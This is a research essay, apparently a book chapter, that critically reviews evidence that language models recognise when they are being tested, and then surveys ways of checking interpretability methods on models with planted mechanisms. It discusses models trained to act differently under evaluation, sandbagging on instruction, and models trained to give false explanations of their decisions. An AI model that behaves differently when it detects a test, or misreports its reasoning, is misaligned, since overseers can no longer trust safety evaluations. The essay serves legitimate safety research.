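In the film-review network, suppose that patching along w flips the verdict. The network may use the reviewer's judgement along w. Or w may contain the star rating. Or w may track the judgement but reach the output only through a route that is normally idle. Two further interventions distinguish these explanations:

| Added intervention | Network uses the judgement along w | w contains the stars | Patch opens an idle route |
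|---|---|---|---|
| Patch between reviews with opposite judgements and the same stars | Verdict flips | No change | Verdict flips |
| Repeat the original patch with normally idle units held at their usual values | Verdict flips | Verdict flips | No change |

The second intervention works in the three-unit network, where comparing connected parts did not. With x₂ held at 0, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 0, −1) and the output stays at −1, while patching along x₃ gives (−1, 0, 1) and the output still flips. Deleting w, however, would harm the verdict under all three explanations.

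Nobody has a list of the idle units in a large network, but a researcher can record the range of each later component's contribution on ordinary reviews, then patch along w again while keeping every component within its range. If the verdict no longer flips, the original patch probably depended on activity that ordinary reviews do not produce. The ranges have to come from both favourable and unfavourable reviews, because a component that is idle on unfavourable reviews may be active on favourable ones, and keeping it idle would also block a route the model normally uses.

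## What remains of the evidence that models recognise tests once the probe is discounted?

Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results are informative only if the models behave in much the same way when nobody is testing them. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Much of the evidence for it comes from probes, and two papers from 2026 show that these probes respond largely to the format and wording of prompts. How much that matters depends on which claim the probes were supporting. There are at least four:

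1. Models can tell tests from real use when asked.
2. They represent the difference internally.
3. That representation changes what they do.
4. It gets stronger as models get larger.

The first claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't need a probe. The second is that models represent being tested, and the third is that they use that representation. The fourth compares models, so it needs a score that means the same thing for each of them.

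### Asking models directly

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, against about 0.92 for people, according to Devbunova (2026) in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated the test with 500 chat transcripts on 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. (They quote a human score of 0.819 from the same earlier study, perhaps because they used only the chats.)

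Tests usually look like tests. They have lettered options or a tidy word problem, while real requests are conversational. Devbunova therefore built a set of prompts that crosses format with purpose:

| | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT requests as users typed them |

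Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify prompts from four public benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual) and from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Two models' scores fell from 0.676 and 0.644 on the transcripts to 0.508 and 0.491 on these prompts. Both models recognised over 90% of the test questions in benchmark format, but they also classified nearly all the rewritten real requests as tests.

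These results limit the first claim but do not refute it. A model that recognises tests by their format can do so as long as tests keep that format, and it could behave differently on them for that reason alone. The format is a confound only for the stronger claim that the model works out what a prompt is for, and the open models provide very little evidence for that claim.

Another drawback of asking a model whether something is a test is that the question introduces the idea of a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) instead examined what six open-weight models wrote without being asked about tests. They used 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and had GPT-5.4 check the answers for signs that the model had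 recognised the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none.

Frontier models may comment on tests more often. Heidari and colleagues cite reports of evaluation awareness in documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published about their own models. One example, which does not depend on a probe, comes from a 2026 Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). An outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

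### Probes scored on texts that look different

Nguyen and colleagues argued that probes avoid the problem with asking a model directly, because they bypass its answer. Their main contrast set pairs a question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated with the answer "Yes" or "No". The probe direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. The researchers computed a direction from each of six contrast sets at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, giving 480 candidates, and kept the best layer for each set.

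Nguyen and colleagues scored the candidate directions on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labelled as testing or real use. The six selected directions had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, and the yes-or-no direction scored 0.816. They chose layers by their scores on these same items, which inflates the results somewhat. The controls scored lower, at 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters, so they concluded that the probe was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

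The controls for length and special characters were too weak. In the SAD items, the "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "real use" examples are requests from users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on word counts and got an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and "write" and "me" indicated a user. Noël cautions that comparing this classifier with the probe is unfair, because the classifier was trained on the SAD labels and the probe was not. But the result means that any direction that partly tracks multiple-choice format can score well on these items.

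Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 matched pairs, in which a prompt mentions either a real user or an AI evaluator, and concluded that surface features were unlikely to dominate the direction. Both prompts in a pair have the same format, but they scored the probe by how well it separated MASK prompts from users' conversations, which differ in topic, style and length. Matching the pairs more carefully would not remove this confound. The best layer of each model had an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did worse. These results are still compatible with an "evaluator" direction that overlaps with the model's representation of benchmark-like text, which would be unsurprising if the two often occur together in the training data.

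Repeat studies have not strengthened the evidence much. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) both used a set of 203 contrast pairs and the same 400 SAD items. Together with Nguyen and colleagues' study, the three papers cover more than 20 models but use very nearly the same method, so they would fail the first item of the dependency check.

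### Devbunova's two probes

Devbunova used the crossed prompts to find out what a probe learns from the usual training data. One probe, on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to separate benchmark questions from raw ShareGPT requests of matched length. The other was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

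| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Raw ShareGPT requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the four groups, the standard probe correctly classifies requests as tests or real use 51.1% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. It correctly classifies whether they are in benchmark format 98.3% of the time. Other checks support the reading that the probe detects format. When the requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with the same structure, the probe still labelled almost all of them as real use. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had at first contained answers by accident, and removing these raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to about 94%. Results at the other layers were nearly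 the same.

The second probe may have learned only where each prompt came from. That would explain its result more simply than the claim that models represent the difference, which the result appears to support. Devbunova writes that the probe learned the underlying concept, and Nayan and colleagues describe the result as recovering a genuine signal of context.

Both groups of real-use prompts come from ShareGPT, while both groups of test prompts come from other sources. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, so every source in the test set had also appeared in training. DeepSeek-V3's rewriting preserved the prompts' subject matter and may have added traces of the model's own style. A probe that detected ShareGPT topics, DeepSeek's phrasing or lines of MuTual dialogue would produce much the same numbers.

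The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. Each of these prompts is the first line of a conversation, without the question that made it a test item. Devbunova calls the group an approximation. A person could not tell from one line of small talk that it came from a benchmark, and a model has no obvious way to infer it either, unless it has memorised the dataset. A probe that labels all such lines as tests has probably found some other feature of them, such as that they do not ask an assistant for anything.

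Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that neither probe had seen in training. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. A detector of sources or of request-like text would produce this result, but a detector of evaluation might too, if the prompts read like real requests. The result is still in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that their probe classified 94% of prompts from one sandbagging test, and all those from an insider-trading test, as test-like. The models and datasets differ, but probes that are supposed to detect the same thing classified safety tests in nearly opposite ways.

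The crossed data make one control easy to run. Four groups can be divided into two pairs in three ways. One division separates tests from real use, and another separates benchmark from casual format. The third pairs benchmark questions with raw ShareGPT requests, and MuTual lines with rewritten requests, which corresponds to nothing a model could be aware of. A linear probe can make any of these divisions if the groups form four tight clusters in activation space whose centres do not lie in one plane. A researcher could train a probe on the meaningless division. If that probe also scored about 98%, the second probe's accuracy would show only that the four sources are easy to tell apart.

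Nayan and colleagues offer a different argument for an internal representation that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on paraphrases of held-out ones. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or more, even where the rewriting had reduced one model's own accuracy at classifying the prompts from 57.5% to 33.8%. But this probe did learn from SAD labels, so it is fair to compare it with word counts, which score 0.993 on the original items. Paraphrasing usually leaves a multiple-choice question in that format, so the probe may still be relying on format. Testing word counts on the paraphrases would show whether the probe has found anything more.

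### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël examined a different weakness. To build a direction, a researcher contrasts prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe real use, and nothing in the method determines the wording. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside them. The score was the usual one in studies of model size,

score = maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

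on the 400 SAD items. Here are the results for three pairs on four Qwen2.5 models. In all three, the test framing describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and only the description of real use changes.

| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
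| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Researchers would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they happened to describe an agent, but that it shrinks if they described a private chat. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

Correlations over four points are normally weak evidence, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël replies that the results are repeatable. Slopes computed separately on two halves of the SAD items correlated at 0.874, after an adjustment for the halved sample. So the slopes are not noise from the choice of items, although they describe only four models. The directions also varied with the framing. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while pairs from different framings averaged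 0.37.

To measure how much the choice of framing matters, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural measurements. An examination mark depends on the pupil, but also on the examiner and the questions. The theory splits the variance of the marks among these sources and calculates how far the ranking of pupils would hold up with other examiners and other questions. Here the models are the pupils, and the framings are comparable to examiners. With k framings and n blocks of items, the coefficient is

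Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(r)/kn]

where σ²(m) is the variance due to the model, σ²(mf) is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ²(mi) is the same for items, and σ²(r) is what remains. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking of models never changes, and the conventional minimum is 0.80.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in their scores. With one framing and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Even unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the interaction between model and framing has about 47 times the variance due to the model. Averaging over framings helps much more, but in these data even an unlimited number would raise the coefficient only to 0.541. If models really differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would raise it to 0.80.

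A low coefficient can mean that the instrument is poor or that these four models hardly differ in what it measures. The second is possible because the models' scores, averaged over all framings, differ by only 0.023. Either way, we can learn little about the models from the published difference of 0.102 between them. We cannot assume that the exact figures hold for other models. In two further families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, some correlations were again positive and others negative, but the coefficients across the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

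Noël also asked how well a direction with no content would score. Manek's direction is an average of paired differences, so Noël reversed the sign of each pair at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. Anything the pairs have in common, such as the difference between admitting and denying a test, mostly cancels out. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The scoring method makes such high scores possible. SAD items differ in so many ways that most directions separate them a little. Taking the absolute value lets a direction that points the wrong way score as well as one that points the right way, and taking the best layer favours results that are high by chance.

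Noël ran this comparison on four models with two prompt layouts, because Manek's released code contains both. One model clearly beat its content-free directions under one layout and two others did so under the other, but none did so under both. These results are a strong reason not to read much into those particular scores, but they are not evidence that models lack a representation of being tested, and Noël does not claim that they are.

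### Does it grow with size?

Chaudhary and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increased with model size, following a power law. Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as the models grew. In Qwen2.5, it peaked at 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 billion and then partly recovered.

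Both trends are within the range that Noël produced by changing the framing, so neither study refutes the other. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend changed little when Noël subtracted an estimate of how much choosing the best layer inflates the scores. The correlation with size fell from 0.600 to 0.561. No one has yet made the content-free comparison on their models. A correlation of 0.6 over 15 models is also weaker than the phrase "power law" suggests. Size accounts for about a third of the variance, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.85 even if one treats models from the same family as independent.

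Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not increase with size. This omission makes the trend look more general than it is. They cited earlier reports that Qwen had seen some benchmarks in training, but Manek found no signs that models had memorised the SAD items. Noël found that small Qwen models outscored large ones under exactly half of the framings, whereas memorised items should produce the same pattern under every framing.

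Manek's main finding was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. That layer is poorly determined, because many layers score nearly the same. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in a typical model and across 83% in the worst case.

The best remaining evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests comes from asking the models directly. In Nayan and colleagues' transcript test, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions usually had a larger effect, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. This is weak evidence about whether models recognise tests that don't look like tests, because a model's score on the transcripts did not predict its score on the crossed prompts (rank correlation −0.18).

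### Does the representation change behaviour?

The clearest demonstration comes from a model that researchers had trained to behave differently under test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) continued a model's training on documents saying that it used Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. Anton de la Fuente adds in a LessWrong post that the model learned to treat mentions of "Wood Labs" as a sign of a test, even when a user claimed that it was now deployed. Adding a steering vector still made it behave as though it were deployed.

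This experiment is stronger than most for two reasons. Hua and colleagues took the vector from the original model, before the extra training, so it cannot be a by-product of that training. Type hints also have no connection with multiple-choice format, so the format confound is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers built the link between tests and behaviour themselves. The experiment shows that a direction from an ordinary model can control such a link once it exists, but it doesn't show whether ordinary models have one.

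On ordinary models the evidence is weak. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of the loss they could undo:

recovery = (accuracy after steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5%, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The best of 15 SAE features, each tried at four strengths, recovered 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%.

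Random guessing could explain the emoticon result. The questions have four options, so a model that answered at random would get 25% right, a recovery of 21.9%. The best feature's 25% recovery is an accuracy of 26.4%, which is within sampling error of random guessing on 1,000 questions. Features related to testing and to multiple-choice answers took most of the top places, so the pattern isn't arbitrary, but disrupting the model's choice of a wrong answer would be enough to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest that the steering may only have added noise. The failure of the probe direction is also weak evidence, because the model was underperforming on instruction and didn't need to work out whether it was being tested.

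Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "evaluator" side of their direction, and GPT-5.4 rated, from 0 to 3, how far each model mentioned being tested. In three models the rating rose, with the largest rise between 0.2 and 1.5 points depending on the model. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and often returned nothing. At full strength the steering vector was as long as a typical activation. It also came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it may just make a model more likely to talk about evaluators. In unsteered runs, a prompt's probe score was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with rank correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer.

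Nayan and colleagues found larger effects when they steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once, while steering with random vectors had no effect. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the success rate changed by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests. Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer and steering towards "evaluation" made it less safe, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they detect a test.

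Explicit statements in the prompt produced a similarly puzzling result. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. If models complied less because they were being assessed, describing the situation as real should not have lowered compliance too. Perhaps any remark that raises the stakes lowers compliance.

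Other work also suggests that the effects are often small. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being tested have a limited effect on their behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. When behaviour changes, prompts tend to change it more than steering vectors do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports this for a model trained to output a marker in evaluations. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering was less effective.

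Developers are best placed to run such experiments on frontier models because outsiders usually cannot access the models' activations. Suppose a system card reported that a model did more harm in safety tests after developers steered it away from "evaluation". The model might have been behaving well because it detected the test, or the vector might have weakened its refusals directly. A comparison with random vectors cannot show which explanation is right. A vector for benchmark format would be a better comparison, and so would applying the same "evaluation" vector to harmful requests from real use, where there is no test to detect.

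### What stands

Discarding the probes costs the four claims very different amounts.

| Claim | Supporting methods | Does the format confound reach them? | What stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can tell tests from real use when asked | Classifying transcripts; unprompted remarks | Yes for transcripts, though format is a genuine cue; less clearly for remarks | Some models can, when tests look like tests |
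| They represent the difference internally | Probes built from contrast pairs or labelled prompts | Yes, through the training data, the scoring items or both | Activations separate benchmark-like text from ordinary requests |
| The representation changes behaviour | Steering a specially trained model; steering ordinary models | Probably not for the trained model; possibly for the others | A direction can control a difference that training has created |
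| It grows with size | Probe scores; classifying transcripts | Yes, and probe scores also depend on the framing | A weak trend in classifying transcripts |

The first claim leaves open whether models recognise tests that look like real use. A researcher could collect recent user sessions and realistic safety tests, have one model rewrite them all in the same style, and ask both models and people to identify the tests. If people succeeded and models did not, the models had probably been relying on format.

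Testing the claim about representation would require Devbunova's design with many more sources. Each purpose should appear in each format, a single model should rewrite every prompt, and the test set should contain only benchmarks and user collections that were not used to train the probe. If the probe still separated tests from real use, and clearly outperformed both a word counter and a probe trained on the meaningless division, that would be good evidence that the model represents more than format.

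To test whether ordinary models use such a representation, a researcher would first need a behaviour that differs between matched test and real-use prompts. They would then take the direction from the balanced data, patch the component along it from real-use runs into test runs, and see whether the difference disappears. As a control, patching along a direction for format should leave most of the difference in place.

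To show that test recognition grows with model size, a study would need to test several sizes from each family, score items with balanced formats, and use many framings. Nine or ten framings might be enough, but Noël's stricter calculation, which treats the two kinds of framing separately, gives a requirement of 56 descriptions of a test. The study should also report the score of a content-free direction beside each result. If recognition does grow with size, nearly all framings should give a positive slope. In the three families that Noël measured, between 58% and 83% of them did.

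## Can interpretability methods be checked on models whose mechanism is known?

Nobody knows whether or how Llama-3.3-70B represents tests, so researchers cannot check a probe for evaluation awareness against the right answer. Nearly every finding about a large network has this problem, which is why the film-review case had to use invented error rates.

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on many networks in which someone has deliberately built a known mechanism, and on others that lack it. This shows how often the method detects the mechanism when it is present and how often it reports the mechanism when it is absent. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. If researchers run several methods on the same networks, they can also count how often the methods are wrong together, which matters most for judging agreement between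 them.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The best-known precedent comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulated MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and they simulated it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They explain that engineers understand this chip completely, down to the connections of its 3,510 transistors.

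First they removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only that game happened to need, but a careless researcher could have concluded that some were specialized for Donkey Kong.

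They also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew that the ones they examined had no direct connection with it. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic). For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six components recovered the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals exist in the chip, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information.

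If a transistor had tracked brightness and also been necessary for Donkey Kong, the finding about its role would have looked robust, because both an observation and an intervention supported it. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running games. But the chip was still a far better subject than a brain, since they could record everything, remove any part cleanly and repeat the experiment exactly.

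### Three ways to build in a mechanism

One way to get a transformer with a known mechanism is to write its weights without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces such weights from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler works out which values each variable in the program can take. It turns operations on single tokens into MLPs and operations that combine tokens into attention heads, then arranges these in layers. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations.

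One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", an MLP first writes 1, 0, 0, 1 to mark each "x". An attention head then averages these marks from the start up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The whole model uses 14 numbers per token, 12 of which hold the input embedding.

Even this tiny model can show how a probe misleads. The embedding has a separate entry for each possible token, so a probe for "is this token x?" would be perfectly accurate before the MLP runs. A probe on the embedding alone would still be perfectly accurate after the MLP, but the attention head then reads only the MLP's marks, so deleting the embedding's entry for "x" at that point would not change the output. With an ordinary language model, a researcher would have to discover this by experiment, but here it follows from the program.

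Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so another approach is to train a network to implement a given circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained this way, with circuits generated by Tracr. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs at the locations assigned to the circuit's variables, and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as the program requires. They also penalise any effect on the output from components outside the circuit. An earlier version of the method, which lacked the second penalty, failed to produce the intended circuits.

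Researchers can also finetune an existing language model until it follows a hidden rule or has a hidden habit. This gives them a full-sized model, but they know only what rule it follows, which they can test from its answers, and not how its layers implement the rule. The model that learned to write type hints during tests is an example.

### Results on circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four tasks, including arithmetic and the name-completion task IOI. They used four ordinary language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and one small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. For the small model, they could check directly whether a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. For the ordinary models they had to rely on faithfulness,

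f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full) − m(empty)]

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, "full" is the whole model, and "empty" is the model with every component patched. They calculated f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and summarised the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is small for circuits that behave like the model.

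These summaries can disagree. In the earlier example, unit A added 3 to the score for a verdict and unit B subtracted half of what A added, so the full model scored 1.5. A circuit containing only A scores 3, which makes f = 2, while a circuit containing both units has f = 1. The area under the curve favours the circuit without B, even though B helps determine the model's score.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep. For finding variables, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features did no better than single neurons. DAS had an advantage because it trains its directions for patching, and the benchmark scores them by patching on new examples. A direction would also score well if patching it changed the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The comparison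 between SAE features and single neurons is still informative, because neither was trained for patching.

Teams later competed on the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that ensembles did particularly well at finding circuits. This is indirect evidence that the combined rankings made partly different errors, because averaging rankings with identical errors would not improve them. Nonlinear methods did much better than before at finding variables, but their scores should also be compared with scores on a randomised network, because flexible maps can fit even random networks.

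*InterpBench* tested methods on its own models and found that ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect when patched, identified the true circuit much better than methods that learn a mask over the components. It found no clear difference in performance between ACDC and EAP-IG.

### Pando's hidden rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether internal access helps, in *Pando*. They finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy followed its own randomly chosen decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions honestly, some learned to give a false explanation citing other fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

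A second language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to work out the rule. A third model used the proposed rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 new cases, and the table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information used | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
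| With relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| With ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| With SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| With the logit lens, which reads activations as word predictions | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| With the copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Search for decision trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

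The gradient methods helped in all three conditions. The other tools stayed close to the baseline, although circuit tracing fell 2.3 points below it for copies with honest explanations. Asking the copy to explain itself worked best when the copy was honest and worst when it wasn't. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of model they have, so no single error rate describes that method.

The gradient methods look less impressive beside the tree search in the last row. Using only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a tree, that program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching for copies with false explanations. The decisions evidently contained more information than the language model extracted from them, so better reasoning about the same examples might have replaced part of what the gradients added. The gradients still helped for copies with no explanation, where the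 rules inferred with relevance patching named the right fields with an F1 score (which combines missed fields and false alarms) of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% from the decisions alone and 68.0% for the tree search.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in each tool's scores in the car scenario was explained by whether a field belonged to the rule, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The share was about 56% for relevance patching, 19% for ordinary gradients, and about 2% or less for the logit lens and SAE features. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it. This is the same mismatch between presence and use, but the researchers could measure it here because they had chosen the rule.

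### A better score for a worse circuit

A method that finds a good circuit may not help if the researcher then uses a bad score to choose among the candidates. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness scores on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten tasks from InterpBench. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Their main score was based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

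In pairs of circuits that automatic methods had found in the language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method, when activations from other prompts replaced the missing components. When zeros replaced them, the rate rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%, not much better than chance. Many of the errors made with activations from other prompts were minor, however. The worse circuit's agreement was only one or two percentage points lower on average, measured on 100 prompts, so sampling noise may explain some of these errors.

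Noise cannot explain the largest failures. Geng and colleagues also took the known circuit for one InterpBench task and replaced some of its connections with others. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the altered versions outscored the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons. In those comparisons, a researcher who trusted the score would have rejected the mechanism the network was trained to use, even though the altered versions agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often, on average.

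Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs, and a worse circuit may perform better on the altered inputs. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination reversed the ranking and did so again on new prompts. But they ran no matched random controls, and it would help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

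Geng and colleagues also note that their criterion concerns behaviour, and that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being its mechanism. In their own data, for example, on every InterpBench task the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the full model at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did, yet almost all of them had different connections. Some may still contain the real mechanism. To make their software reproduce the known circuits, Geng and colleagues had to include many extra connections, in one case turning 30 into 587. Two circuits could therefore share the connections that matter and differ widely in the extras.

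### How often are methods wrong together?

A table of average scores doesn't show whether two methods fail on the same models. Two methods that are each right on 80% of models could fail on the same 20% or on completely different ones.

Geng and colleagues provide data close to what is needed. They scored the same pairs of circuits by KL divergence, by the gap between the raw scores for right and wrong answers, and by the gap between their probabilities. Because either circuit in a pair could be the better one, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous ranking is the number of pairs that all three scores ranked correctly divided by the number that all three ranked wrongly. These are the counts for automatically found circuits, with the last row calculated from each score's separate error rate.

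| | Four language-model tasks | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the better circuit | 5,220 | 11,867 |
| All three chose the worse circuit | 1,354 | 3,019 |
| Likelihood ratio of a unanimous choice | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Ratio if the errors were independent | 7.6 | about 12 to 14 |

On the language models, each score alone had a ratio of about 2, so three agreeing scores gave about as much evidence as two independent ones. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the counts pool different tasks and interventions, and one circuit can appear in many pairs. The scores also came from the same runs of the same circuits, which makes shared errors likely. A probe and a steering experiment may or may not be more independent of each other than these scores were.

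Finding out would take a similar table for separate methods. For the film reviews, a researcher could train 100 networks that rely on the reviewer's judgement and 100 that rely only on the stars, then run both methods on all of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Both positive | Probe only | Steering only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on judgement | 66 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
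| Relies only on stars | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |

Each method has the same error rates as in the original example, where two positive results with independent errors had a likelihood ratio of 16. In this table the ratio is 66/16, or about 4.1, compared with 4 for a single positive result. The second method therefore adds almost no evidence, which can't be seen from each method's error rates alone.

The table's usefulness depends on the networks in the bottom row. If they had random weights instead of relying on stars, both methods might give very few false positives, and the ratio would look excellent without measuring how the methods perform on networks that rely on stars. The table also needs many networks to estimate the ratio precisely. Suppose both methods gave a false positive in four of the 100 networks in the bottom row. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 10%,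 so with 64 joint detections in the top row, the ratio could plausibly be from 6 to nearly 60.

Pando shows that building hundreds of test models is practical. The models and code are public, and the fields each model uses are known. Other researchers could therefore count how often two tools select the same irrelevant field.

### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

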